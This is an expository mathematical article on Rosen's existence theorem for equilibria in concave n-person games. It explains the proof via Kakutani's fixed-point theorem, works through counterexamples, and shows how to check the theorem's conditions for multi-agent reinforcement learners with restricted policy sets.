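# Rosen's existence theorem for concave n-person games, and how to check its conditions for learners with restricted policies

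## Games, equilibria and learners with restricted policies

A concave game is one in which each player chooses from a compact, convex set of strategies and receives a payoff that is continuous in everyone's strategies and concave in its own strategy. In 1965 the mathematician J. B. Rosen proved that every such game has an equilibrium, a joint choice of strategies in which no player can raise its payoff by changing only its own strategy. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and reward in a common environment, use the theorem to show that an equilibrium exists even when each program can play only some of the possible policies. The theorem applies only to learning problems that meet its conditions, and some do not.

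### Games and equilibria

An n-person game has players numbered 1 to $n$. Player $i$ picks a strategy $x_i$ from its strategy set $X_i$, and the joint choice determines a payoff $u_i(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ for each player. Write $x_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone except $i$. A best response to $x_{-i}$ is a strategy in $X_i$ that gives player $i$ its highest payoff against $x_{-i}$; there may be several. A Nash equilibrium is a joint strategy $x^*$ in which each player's strategy is a best response to the rest:

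$$u_i(x_i^*, x_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(x_i, x_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every } x_i \in X_i.$$

The idea goes back to Nash's two-page note *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). Each player has a finite list of pure strategies and may also play a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over that list, so payoffs become expected payoffs. Nash treated a joint strategy, which consists of one strategy for each player, as a single point in the product of the players' strategy sets. One joint strategy "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a joint strategy that counters itself, and Nash proved that every such game has one.

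Rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players choose each action with probability 1/3. Other games have more than one. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones. If both choose Bach, the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, these payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get 0. This game has three equilibria: both choose Bach, both choose Stravinsky, or each chooses their own favourite with probability 2/3.

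### Games with several states

Rock-paper-scissors ends after one move, but most learning problems go on for many moves in changing circumstances. The usual model for them is the stochastic game, which *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) and many other recent papers call a Markov game. The game has a set of states. In each state, all players choose actions at once, and their joint action determines each player's reward and the probability of moving to each possible next state. The model reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard model of single-agent reinforcement learning, when there is only one player, and to a matrix game such as rock-paper-scissors when there is only one state.

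A policy $\pi_i$ gives, for each state, a probability for each action. Bowling and Veloso (2011), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, measure the worth of a joint policy $\pi$ to player $i$ by its discounted value from a given start state $s_0$:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, E\left[r_i^t \mid s_0, \pi\right].$$

Here $r_i^t$ is the player's reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. Once each player has a set of policies to choose from and a value to maximise, a stochastic game is an ordinary n-person game whose strategies are the policies and whose payoffs are the values.

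*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* counts a joint policy as an equilibrium only if, from every initial state, no player can gain by changing only its own policy. This is stronger than requiring the same from a single start state. A player that can use any policy can meet the stronger requirement without giving up value in any state, because against fixed opponents some single policy is best from all states. A player with fewer policies may have to give up value in one state to gain it in another, so Bowling and Veloso consider only the value from $s_0$.

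Players could also randomise by drawing one complete deterministic policy at the start and following it throughout, which is called a mixture of policies. Bowling and Veloso prefer to set action probabilities separately in each state, partly because this takes far fewer numbers (30 instead of 59,049 with three actions and ten states). They add that it is hard to make sense of a learner committing to a policy once, at the start of play. Averaging two policies state by state is different from tossing a coin between them, and this difference causes much of the trouble with concavity.

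### The shape of a policy set

*Unconstrained convex optimization* (Davenport and Romberg, 2026) defines a set as convex if it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points, meaning that for any $x$ and $y$ in the set, $\theta x + (1-\theta) y$ is also in the set for every $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Tibshirani, in *Convexity I*, uses a standard textbook's picture of a convex set as a region where every point is visible from every other. A rectangular room is convex, but a kidney-shaped one is not, because the bend hides one end from the other.

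A set of vectors is compact if it is bounded and closed, meaning that it does not extend to infinity and that it contains its limit points. The numbers from 0 to 1, including both endpoints, form a compact set. If 1 is removed, the set is no longer compact, and a player whose payoff for playing $x$ is $x$ has no best response, because 0.99 is better than 0.9, 0.999 is better than 0.99, and so on. On a non-empty compact set, a continuous payoff always reaches its maximum.

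A function is concave if a straight line segment between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. When a player's payoff is concave in their own strategy, a strategy halfway between two of the player's strategies gives a payoff at least as high as the average of those two payoffs. A payoff that is linear in the player's own strategy also counts as concave, because the segment then lies on the graph.

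In each state, a policy is a list of probabilities, one per action, which can be treated as a point. With two actions one number is enough, and the possible choices fill the line segment from 0 to 1. With three actions they fill a triangle whose corners are the three pure choices. In general they fill a simplex, the set of all non-negative vectors whose entries add up to 1, which is both convex and compact. A policy picks one point from such a simplex in every state, so the set of all policies is a product of simplices, one per state, which Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, write as $\Delta(\mathcal{A}_i)^{\mathcal{S}}$.

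Take two states with two actions in each. The probability of the first action in state one gives a horizontal coordinate, the same probability in state two gives a vertical one, and the set of all policies is a square. Every restriction on the learner cuts some figure out of that square:

- Deterministic policies are its four corners.
- A learner that must give each action a probability of at least 0.1 has a smaller square, from 0.1 to 0.9 on each side.
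- A learner that cannot tell the two states apart has only the diagonal on which the two coordinates are equal. Its policies are tied policies.

The smaller square and the diagonal are convex. The four corners are not.

### Why learners have restricted policies

Bowling and Veloso count as a limitation "anything that can restrict the agent from learning or playing optimal policies". Some limitations are physical, while designers choose others to keep learning feasible when a problem has too many states for any learner to treat one by one. Bowling and Veloso give two formal models of limitations and note which limitations fit each naturally.

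| Limitation | Effect on the learner | Fits an implicit game | Fits a restricted policy space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken actuators | Some movements no longer work | yes | yes |
| Hardwired behaviour | A reflex, such as stopping near an obstacle, overrides the policy | yes | yes |
| Poor control | Actions do not always come out as intended | yes | yes |
| State aliasing | Some states look alike | no | yes |
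| Reward shaping | The designer adds rewards for apparent progress | yes | no |
| Exploration | Every action keeps a minimum probability | yes | yes |
| State abstraction and options | One choice governs a whole group of states | no | yes |
| Subproblem reuse | A ready-made solution dictates play in part of the state space | no | yes |
| Parameterised policies | A few parameters set the probabilities in all states | no | yes |

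An implicit game is a second stochastic game in which the limited learner plays without any limitation. If a robot's left motor fails, for example, the implicit game keeps the action "turn left" but gives it the same effect as doing nothing. More generally, each action in the implicit game translates into a set of probabilities over the original actions, so the player never gains an option that it did not have. When a limitation can be represented this way, the limited players have an equilibrium. A. M. Fink proved in 1964 that every discounted stochastic game has an equilibrium, and an equilibrium of the implicit game is also one for the limited players.

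The translation operates separately in each state, so it does not work for state aliasing, abstraction, subproblem reuse or parameterised policies. Under these limitations, a learner's choice in one state dictates its choice in another. They are also the limitations that let learning scale to large problems.

Bowling and Veloso's other model covers them. A restricted policy space for player $i$ is a non-empty, compact subset $\overline{\Pi}_i$ of the set $\Pi_i$ of all its policies. A restricted best response is a policy in $\overline{\Pi}_i$ that does at least as well against the others as any other policy in $\overline{\Pi}_i$. A restricted equilibrium is a joint policy $\pi^*$, with every $\pi_i^*$ in $\overline{\Pi}_i$, such that

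$$V_i^{(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*)}(s_0) \ge V_i^{(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*)}(s_0) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every } \pi_i \in \overline{\Pi}_i.$$

The only difference from a Nash equilibrium is that $\pi_i$ ranges over the policies player $i$ can play, so each player compares its policy only with those alternatives.

Barakat and colleagues enforce minimum exploration by replacing each policy $\pi_i(a|s)$ with $(1-\alpha)\,\pi_i(a|s) + \alpha/|\mathcal{A}_i|$, where $|\mathcal{A}_i|$ is the number of actions. With three actions and $\alpha = 0.3$, every action has probability at least 0.1.

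A designer can require or encourage closeness to a reference policy, which is not on Bowling and Veloso's list, in two ways. The first is to forbid policies whose KL divergence from the reference (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) exceeds some limit. This shrinks the policy set and leaves the payoff unchanged. The second is to penalize the divergence in the payoff. In one of their examples, Barakat and colleagues subtract from a player's payoff a multiple of the divergence between its policy's state-action visit frequencies and a fixed target, such as an expert's frequencies. The player then keeps all its policies, and the payoff needs checking instead. The result is not an implicit game either, because a payoff of this kind is no longer a sum of rewards collected step by step.

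A Nash equilibrium that lies inside the restricted spaces is also a restricted equilibrium, because restricting the players' choices cannot create a profitable deviation. A restricted equilibrium, however, need not be a Nash equilibrium of the full game. Bowling and Veloso consider rock-paper-scissors with a column player who must play paper exactly half the time and may divide the other half between rock and scissors. In the restricted equilibrium, the column player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the row player chooses them with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The row player wins 1/6 per round on average. This is not a Nash equilibrium of the full game, because an unrestricted column player could stop playing paper and win 1/3 per round on average instead of losing 1/6.

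Restrictions can help the restricted player, though never in zero-sum games or in games where all players receive the same reward. In Bach or Stravinsky, if the row player can only choose Bach, the other player's best reply is also Bach, which gives the row player its favourite outcome.

### Why existence matters to a learner

Some learning algorithms explicitly require an equilibrium. Nash-Q, for instance, repeatedly computes an equilibrium of the learner's current estimate of the game and uses it to update that estimate. If the players' limitations leave the game without an equilibrium, Nash-Q cannot carry out this step.

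Many other algorithms never look for an equilibrium. Q-learning, for example, estimates from experience the long-run worth of each action in each state, and moves towards a best response to whatever the other players are doing. But when every player learns this way, their policies can all converge only if an equilibrium exists, by an argument in Bowling (2003), *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations*. A learner is called rational if, whenever the other players' policies converge, its own policy converges to a best response to them. If all players are rational and all their policies converge, each player's final policy is a best response to the others' final policies, so the final joint policy is an equilibrium. If no equilibrium exists, the policies of rational learners therefore cannot all converge.

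Rock-paper-scissors has no restricted equilibrium when both players can use only deterministic policies, which are what Q-learning ordinarily learns. There are nine joint choices. In the three ties, either player could win by switching, and in the other six, the loser could raise its payoff from −1 to 1 by switching. If the players start with rock against paper and the loser always switches to its best response, rock changes to scissors, then paper to rock, then scissors to paper, and after six switches the players are back where they began.

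The policy sets in this example are non-empty and compact but not convex, because each contains only the three corners of a triangle. The full game's only equilibrium is at the triangle's centre. Bowling notes that Q-learners do converge against one another in single-state games where all players share one reward, and in games where repeatedly deleting inferior actions leaves each player with one choice. Even when an equilibrium exists, learners may not converge, because they can keep circling it.

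To apply Rosen's theorem to restricted learners, one first checks that each player's policy set is compact and convex, then that each player's value is continuous in the joint policy, and then that it is concave in the player's own policy. Concavity often fails in games with more than one state. The next checks are whether any constraints tie the players' policies together, whether the equilibrium is unique, and whether learning reaches it.

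## What Rosen proved and how the proof works

Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, allowed each player's choice to limit what the others may choose. Theorem 1 therefore concerns a single set of joint strategies, and games in which each player has a separate strategy set are a special case. Later theorems deal with uniqueness and with a process in which the players gradually adjust their strategies.

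### The theorem

Player $i$'s strategy $x_i$ is a list of $m_i$ real numbers, so a joint strategy $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ is a point in a space of $m_1+\dots+m_n$ dimensions. Let $R$ be the set of joint strategies that the rules of the game allow. Let $X_i$ be the set of strategies that player $i$ uses in at least one point of $R$, and let $S=X_1\times\dots\times X_n$. The set $S$ contains $R$ and may be larger.

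An equilibrium is a point $x^*$ in $R$ from which no player can gain by an allowed change of its own strategy:

$$u_i(x^*) \ge u_i(x_i, x_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every } x_i \text{ with } (x_i,x_{-i}^*)\in R.$$

*Theorem 1 (Rosen, 1965).* Suppose that $R$ is non-empty, convex, closed and bounded, and that each payoff $u_i$ is continuous on $S$ and concave in $x_i$ for every fixed $x_{-i}$. Then the game has an equilibrium.

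Each player's payoff must be continuous in the joint strategy, but it only needs to be concave in that player's own strategy. For example, player 1's payoff can be $x_1x_2$. This is linear, and therefore concave, in $x_1$ for any fixed $x_2$, even though along the diagonal $x_1=x_2$ it equals $x_1^2$, which is convex.

When the players choose independently, $R$ is the whole product $X_1\times\dots\times X_n$. A product of non-empty sets is convex and compact exactly when each set is, so one can check each player's set separately. Most papers on learning use this form. Nash's finite games also have it, with a simplex of mixed strategies for each player and a payoff that is linear in the player's own probabilities. So do the games in *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025), where a strategy is again a point in a simplex, but its entries are shares of a budget and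 the payoffs are quite different from Nash's.

A small two-player game shows what the general form adds. *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen* (Calderón and Cotrina, 2023) takes the example from earlier work. The players choose non-negative numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ subject to the shared constraint $2x_1+x_2\le 1$, so $R$ is a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1/2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Player 1's payoff is $-(x_1-2)^2$ and player 2's is $-(x_2-2)^2$. Each player does better the closer its number is to 2, so each raises its number until the constraint stops it. Every point on the sloping edge of the triangle is an equilibrium, because neither player can go higher unless the other comes down.

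### Rosen's sum

Nash looked for a joint strategy that counters itself, but in the triangle the players' best moves can combine into a point that isn't allowed. If both players are at 0, player 1's best allowed move is to 1/2 and player 2's is to 1. Together these moves give $(1/2,1)$, which is outside the triangle because $2\cdot\tfrac12+1=2$ exceeds the limit of 1.

Rosen's solution was to choose the whole joint response at once, from inside $R$. Kapron and Samieefar (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory*, set out the argument in modern notation. It starts from a function of two joint strategies:

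$$\rho(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^n u_i(y_i,x_{-i}).$$

Here $x$ is the players' current joint strategy and $y$ is a proposed one. Each term is the payoff one player would get by switching to its part of $y$ while the others stayed at $x$.

This differs from the players' total payoff at $y$, where they all move together. In one prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The total payoff is highest when both cooperate. But for any $x$, $\rho(x,y)$ is highest when $y$ is mutual defection, because each player does better by defecting against any fixed choice of the other. Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium.

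The payoffs have to be defined on $S$, not only on $R$, because $(y_i,x_{-i})$ combines parts of two allowed points and may violate the shared constraint. With separate strategy sets, $S=R$, so this problem does not arise.

Let $\Gamma(x)$ be the set of best proposals from $x$:

$$\Gamma(x)=\{\,y\in R : \rho(x,y)\ge\rho(x,z)\ \text{for every } z\in R\,\}.$$

The rest of the proof shows that some $x^*$ is among its own best proposals, and that such a point is an equilibrium.

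### The best proposals form a well-behaved set

The function $\rho$ is continuous because it is a sum of continuous functions. For fixed $x$, player $i$'s term depends on $y$ only through $y_i$ and is concave in $y_i$ by assumption, so it is concave in $y$. Since $\rho$ is the sum of these terms, it is also concave in $y$. The proof uses the concavity of the payoffs only in this step.

Because $R$ is non-empty and compact and $\rho$ is continuous, $\rho(x,\cdot)$ reaches a maximum on $R$. So $\Gamma(x)$ always has at least one member.

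Now suppose that $y$ and $y'$ both reach the maximum, $M$, and take a point between them. It lies in $R$, because $R$ is convex, and concavity gives

$$\rho(x,\theta y+(1-\theta)y')\ \ge\ \theta M+(1-\theta)M = M.$$

No point of $R$ can exceed $M$, so the point in between reaches $M$ too. Hence $\Gamma(x)$ is convex.

The last property is that $\Gamma(x)$ varies upper semicontinuously with $x$. For a map into a compact set whose values are closed, this is the same as having a closed graph: if points $x^k$ converge to $x$, and best proposals $y^k$ from those points converge to $y$, then $y$ must be a best proposal from $x$. To check it, take any $z$ in $R$. For every $k$,

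$$\rho(x^k,y^k)\ge\rho(x^k,z).$$

Both sides converge because $\rho$ is continuous, and in the limit $\rho(x,y)\ge\rho(x,z)$. The point $y$ is in $R$ because $R$ is closed. Since $z$ was arbitrary, $y$ belongs to $\Gamma(x)$.

Upper semicontinuity lets the set of best proposals suddenly grow at a point, but a limit of best proposals can never drop out of it. Matching pennies shows the difference. Two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, with player 2's payoffs reversed. If they show heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$, player 1's expected payoff is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, and

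$$\rho\big((p,q),(p',q')\big)=(2p'-1)(2q-1)-(2p-1)(2q'-1).$$

The best $p'$ is 1 when $q$ is above 1/2 and 0 when $q$ is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2 the first term vanishes, so every $p'$ from 0 to 1 is equally good. A single-valued function would have to jump between 0 and 1 here, but the set-valued map contains the whole interval there, including the limits from both sides.

### Kakutani's theorem and the last step

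According to Debreu (1975), the fixed-point theorem used in the proof is Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 reformulation of a lemma that John von Neumann proved in 1937 for a model of economic growth.

*Kakutani's theorem.* Let $C$ be a non-empty, compact, convex set in a Euclidean space. Suppose $\Gamma$ assigns to each point of $C$ a non-empty convex subset of $C$ and has a closed graph. Then there is a point $x^*$ in $C$ with $x^*\in\Gamma(x^*)$.

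When $C$ is the interval from 0 to 1, drawing the graph inside a square shows why this is true. If $\Gamma$ is an ordinary continuous function, its graph starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. A set-valued map may jump, but its convex value at each jump fills the gap with a vertical segment, so the graph still cannot cross the diagonal without touching it.

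This argument fails without convex values. Let $\Gamma(x)$ be $\{1\}$ for $x$ below 1/2, $\{0\}$ for $x$ above 1/2, and the two-point set $\{0,1\}$ at 1/2. The graph is closed, but it jumps over the diagonal at 1/2, so there is no fixed point. Replacing $\{0,1\}$ with the whole interval $[0,1]$ makes 1/2 a fixed point.

All of the theorem's conditions hold for Rosen's map on $R$, so there is an $x^*$ in $R$ that maximises $\rho(x^*,\cdot)$. Suppose that $x^*$ were not an equilibrium. Then some player $i$ would have a strategy $z_i$, with $(z_i,x_{-i}^*)$ in $R$, that gave it a higher payoff. Take the proposal $y=(z_i,x_{-i}^*)$, in which only player $i$ moves. Every other player's term in $\rho(x^*,y)$ is the same as in $\rho(x^*,x^*)$, because that term holds player $i$ at $x_i^*$. What remains is

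$$\rho(x^*,y)-\rho(x^*,x^*)=u_i(z_i,x_{-i}^*)-u_i(x^*)>0.$$

This contradicts the choice of $x^*$ as a maximiser, so $x^*$ is an equilibrium, and the proof is complete.

In matching pennies the only fixed point is $p=q=1/2$, where $\Gamma$ returns the whole square. The proof gives no way to find it. Repeatedly applying $\Gamma$ from $(1,1)$ leads to $(1,0)$, $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, and back to $(1,1)$. Kapron and Samieefar prove that finding even an approximate equilibrium in games of Rosen's type is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard, in the worst case, as finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a finite game.

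With separate strategy sets, the fixed points of $\Gamma$ are exactly the equilibria. Each term of $\rho(x,y)$ then involves a different, freely chosen $y_i$, so the sum is at its maximum when every term is, and $\Gamma(x)$ is the set of joint strategies that counter $x$ in Nash's sense. With a shared constraint, some equilibria may not be fixed points of $\Gamma$. In the triangle game, $\rho(x,y)$ is $-(y_1-2)^2-(y_2-2)^2$ for every $x$, so $\Gamma(x)$ contains only $(0,1)$, the point of the triangle nearest to $(2,2)$. Calderón and Cotrina use this example to show that Rosen's construction finds only this one of the equilibria along the edge.

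### What goes wrong without each condition

A player with payoff $x$ on the interval from 0 up to but not including 1 has no best response, as the last section explained. The player also has none on the closed but unbounded set of all numbers from 0 upwards, because $x$ has no maximum there either. In both cases the set $\Gamma(x)$ is empty, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply.

The theorem also needs continuity. Suppose a single player chooses $x$ from $[0,1]$ and receives $x$, except that the payoff at $x=1$ is 0. The strategy set is compact and convex, and the payoff is concave, since a concave function can drop at an endpoint of its interval. But the payoff can get as close to 1 as the player likes without reaching it, so again there is no maximum.

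A game may also have no equilibrium if a player's payoff jumps as the other player's strategy changes, even when every player always has a best response. Let both players choose from $[0,1]$. Player 1's payoff is $x$ if $y<1/2$ and $-x$ if $y\ge 1/2$, and player 2's payoff is $-(x-y)^2$. Each payoff is continuous and concave in the player's own strategy. Player 2's best response is to copy player 1, so an equilibrium would need $x=y$. Player 1's best response is 1 if $y<1/2$ and 0 otherwise, so the only candidates are $x=y=0$ and $x=y=1$. Player 1 would switch to 1 in the first case and to 0 in the second, so there is no equilibrium. This failure is easy to miss if one checks continuity only in each player's own strategy.

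An equilibrium can also fail to exist when concavity is the only condition missing. On $[0,1]$, let player 1 choose $x$ and receive $(x-y)^2$, and let player 2 choose $y$ and receive $-(x-y)^2$, so player 1 wants the numbers far apart and player 2 wants them close. Player 2's best response is $y=x$, which leaves player 1 with 0, and player 1 could then gain by moving anywhere else, so there is no equilibrium. The cause is player 1's best responses, which are 1 when $y<1/2$, 0 when $y>1/2$, and both 0 and 1 when $y=1/2$. The points between 0 and 1 are worse, so the set of best responses at $y=1/2$ is not convex, and the graph has the same gap as in the example above.

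As for the convexity of the strategy set, rock-paper-scissors between players limited to deterministic policies has compact sets and continuous payoffs, but no equilibrium.

These examples show that one cannot drop a condition from the theorem, but a game that breaks a condition may still have an equilibrium. If both players in the squared-distance game received $(x-y)^2$, neither payoff would be concave, yet $(0,1)$ would be an equilibrium because it gives both players the largest possible payoff.

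### From Nash to Rosen

Nash had also used Kakutani's theorem in 1950, and credited the mathematician David Gale with suggesting it. Debreu counts this as the first use of the theorem on a problem of social equilibrium. Over the next fifteen years, mathematicians and economists generalized Nash's setting in several ways.

One way to extend Nash's theorem beyond finite games is to let players mix over infinitely many pure strategies. A mixed strategy is then a probability distribution over a continuum. A finite list of numbers cannot generally describe such a distribution, so Kakutani's theorem for Euclidean spaces does not apply. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, extended the theorem to a wide class of infinite-dimensional spaces, as Ky Fan did in the same year. Glicksberg concluded that every game with compact sets of pure strategies and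 continuous payoffs has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, even if the payoffs are not concave.

The game with the squared distance illustrates this. If player 1 tosses a fair coin between 0 and 1, player 2's expected payoff from $y$ is $-\tfrac14-(y-\tfrac12)^2$, which is highest at $y=1/2$. Against $y=1/2$, player 1 gets 1/4 at either end and less in between, so the coin toss is a best response. Mixing gives the game the equilibrium it lacked in pure strategies, because a payoff is always linear in a player's mixing probabilities. Glicksberg also noted that equilibria still exist when a player may use only a closed convex subset of its mixed strategies, which is already a theorem about restricted players in games with one move.

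Debreu's *A social equilibrium existence theorem* (1952) covers systems in which each agent's available choices depend on the actions of all the others. The theorem requires each agent's set of available choices to be non-empty and convex, and to vary continuously with the others' actions. Nash's result is a special case, and Kenneth Arrow and Debreu used the theorem in 1954 to prove that a competitive economy has an equilibrium.

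A convex set $R$ of joint strategies does not guarantee this, as another example from Calderón and Cotrina shows. Player 1 chooses a point $(a,b)$ in a half-disc of radius 1, centred at $(0,1)$, with $a\ge 0$. Player 2 chooses a height between 0 and a limit that depends on player 1's point. The set $R$ is the smallest convex set that contains the half-disc at height 0 and a vertical segment of height 1 at the origin. The limit is 1 at the origin but 0 everywhere else on the curved edge, even arbitrarily close to the origin. Player 2's available set therefore jumps at the origin, so the theorem of Arrow and Debreu does not apply directly. Rosen's theorem does apply, because its only requirement on the constraint is that $R$ be compact and convex.

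### Why quasi-concavity is enough for separate strategy sets

In return, Debreu's theorem asks less of the payoffs than Rosen's. A payoff is quasi-concave in a player's own strategy if a point between two strategies is never worse than the worse of the two:

$$u_i(\theta x_i+(1-\theta)x_i',\,x_{-i})\ \ge\ \min\{u_i(x_i,x_{-i}),\,u_i(x_i',x_{-i})\}.$$

A payoff is quasi-concave if the strategies that give the player at least a certain payoff always form a convex set. Every concave payoff is quasi-concave, but not the reverse. For example, $x^2$ on $[0,1]$ is quasi-concave because it only rises, but it isn't concave because it curves upwards. Any payoff on an interval with a single peak and no valley is also quasi-concave, whatever its curvature.

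By the Debreu–Glicksberg–Fan theorem, a game has a Nash equilibrium if each player's strategy set is non-empty, compact and convex, and each player's payoff is continuous in the joint strategy and quasi-concave in that player's own strategy.

The proof does not need Rosen's sum. Player $i$'s best responses to $x_{-i}$ are the strategies that give at least the maximum payoff, so they form a convex set by quasi-concavity. This set is never empty, and the same limit argument as before shows that the graph of the best responses is closed. Combining the players' best responses gives a map from the product of the strategy sets into itself. This map has non-empty convex values and a closed graph, so it has a fixed point by Kakutani's theorem.

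With a shared constraint, Rosen has to add the payoffs together, and a sum of quasi-concave functions need not be quasi-concave. Suppose that two players choose non-negative numbers with $x_1+x_2\le 1$, and let

$$u_1(x)=(1+x_2)\,x_1^2,\qquad u_2(x)=(1+x_1)\,x_2^2.$$

Each payoff rises with the player's own number, so both are quasi-concave, and every point with $x_1+x_2=1$ is an equilibrium. But $\rho(x,y)=(1+x_2)y_1^2+(1+x_1)y_2^2$ is largest at a corner of the triangle. The best proposal is $(1,0)$ if $x_2>x_1$ and $(0,1)$ if $x_1>x_2$. If $x_1=x_2$, both corners are best and the points between them are not. Rosen's map sends each of these corners to the other, so it has no fixed point, even though the game has infinitely many equilibria.

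A different method of proof avoids this weakness. Calderón and Cotrina report a theorem of Bueno and colleagues that an equilibrium exists on a shared compact convex set when the payoffs are continuous and merely quasi-concave. Instead of adding up payoffs, that proof uses the directions in which each player's payoff improves. These directions don't depend on the size of the payoff, so the differences in the players' scales that caused the problem in the example above no longer matter.

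Calderón and Cotrina also derive Rosen's theorem from the 1952 theorem for separate sets. They construct a game with two new players, who each choose a point from $R$. The first chooses $x$ and gets a higher payoff the closer $x$ is to the second player's choice $y$. The second chooses $y$ to maximise $\rho(x,y)$. Both choose from a compact convex set, neither player's choice restricts the other's, and each payoff is concave in the player's own choice, so this game has an equilibrium. In equilibrium, the first player matches the second, so $x=y$. Since $y$ maximises $\rho(x,\cdot)$, $x$ does too. By the last step of Rosen's proof, $x$ is an equilibrium of the original game.

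All the theorems in the table assume continuous payoffs and compact sets.

| Theorem | What the players may choose | Payoff in the player's own strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, 1950 | A simplex for each player | Linear |
| Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan, 1952 | A separate convex set for each player | Quasi-concave |
| Arrow and Debreu, 1954 | A convex set for each player that varies continuously with the others' choices | Quasi-concave |
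| Rosen, 1965 | One convex set of joint strategies | Concave |
| Bueno and colleagues | One convex set of joint strategies | Quasi-concave |

The assumption that $R$ is convex can sometimes be relaxed. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) gives conditions for existence when each constraint is concave in each player's strategy separately, in which case $R$ may not be convex.

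Bowling and Veloso rely on Rosen's theorem for limited learners in matrix games. They need it, or a similar theorem, only for convex policy sets with curved edges, such as a disc. If a learner's policy set is the convex hull of finitely many policies, such as a triangle, an implicit game would be enough to prove existence. The 1952 theorem would also cover the curved sets, because each learner has its own policy set and its payoff in a matrix game is linear in its own policy. For learners without a shared constraint, the condition to check is therefore quasi-concavity, which a payoff can satisfy without being concave.

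## Checking the policy sets and the continuity of payoffs

One can describe a learner's strategy as a table of action probabilities, as the parameters of a network, or as a mixture of policies. The same game can fail the conditions for existence under one description and meet them under another, so one chooses a description before checking the conditions.

### What counts as a strategy

Payoffs are fairly easy to handle as functions of the action probabilities, because the discounted value is continuous in those probabilities and, in a game with one state, linear in each player's own. The policy set is harder to handle, because it may be curved or consist of separate points.

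When a learner's strategy is its parameter vector, the designer can restrict every parameter to between $-B$ and $B$, which makes the strategy set convex and compact. The payoff is continuous as long as the action probabilities vary continuously with the parameters. Concavity is harder to establish, because the parameters pass through a nonlinear function before they affect the payoff.

Both descriptions give the player the same policies, so a joint choice of parameters is an equilibrium exactly when the resulting joint policy is, and an existence proof under either description is enough. Suppose a player in a one-state game has two actions and plays the first with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ lies between −5 and 5. The possible probabilities form a closed interval, and the payoff is linear in the probability, so Rosen's conditions hold. The payoff is not concave in $\theta$,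 because the curve $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ is S-shaped. But it is monotone in $\theta$ and therefore quasi-concave, which is enough for existence when players choose independently.

Rosen's conditions are easiest to check for mixtures of policies. The set of all mixtures over a class of policies is always convex, and it is compact if the class is. The expected payoff is linear in the mixing probabilities, so if the class is compact and payoffs are continuous, all the conditions hold, even for deterministic policies. The resulting equilibrium is weaker, however, because it may require drawing a policy at random, which a learner training a single policy does not do.

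### Common restrictions

Probabilities are bounded, so in a game with finitely many states and actions a policy set is compact if it is closed. The table below also records whether a set is statewise convex, which is Bowling and Veloso's term for a product of convex sets, one per state. The player can then choose the probabilities in each state independently. Equivalently, a set is statewise convex if averaging any two of its policies gives another policy in the set, even when the weights differ between states. This matters in games with several states, where ordinary convexity of the policy sets does not guarantee an equilibrium.

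| Restriction | Closed? | Convex? | Statewise convex? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum exploration | yes | yes | yes | Each minimum is a linear inequality within one state |
| Forbidden actions | yes | yes | yes | Certain probabilities in a state equal 0 |
| KL limit in each state | yes | yes | yes | KL divergence is convex in the policy, and each state has its own limit |
| KL limit averaged with fixed state weights | yes | yes | no | All states share one budget |
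| Tied policies | yes | yes | no | A change in one state forces the same change in others |
| Convex hull of finitely many fixed policies | yes | yes | usually no | One set of weights applies in every state |
| Deterministic policies | yes | no | no | The average of two different actions is random |
| Softmax, one unbounded parameter per state and action | no | yes | yes | Probabilities can approach 0 but never reach it |
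| Softmax, one parameter per state and action, each from $-B$ to $B$ | yes | yes | yes | The limits amount to linear inequalities in each state |
| Softmax with shared parameters | if they are bounded | usually no | usually no | The class is typically a curved surface |
| Neural network | if its weights are bounded | usually no | usually no | The class is typically a curved surface |

Minimum exploration needs an exact floor. If the rule is only that every action must have some positive probability, the set is not closed.

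The intersection of closed convex policy sets is closed and convex, but it may be empty, and the theorem requires a non-empty set. Suppose a reference policy has probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the learner must give every action a probability of at least 0.1. The permitted policy closest to the reference in KL divergence is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and its divergence from the reference is about 0.30. A KL limit of 0.2 would therefore leave the learner with no permitted policy.

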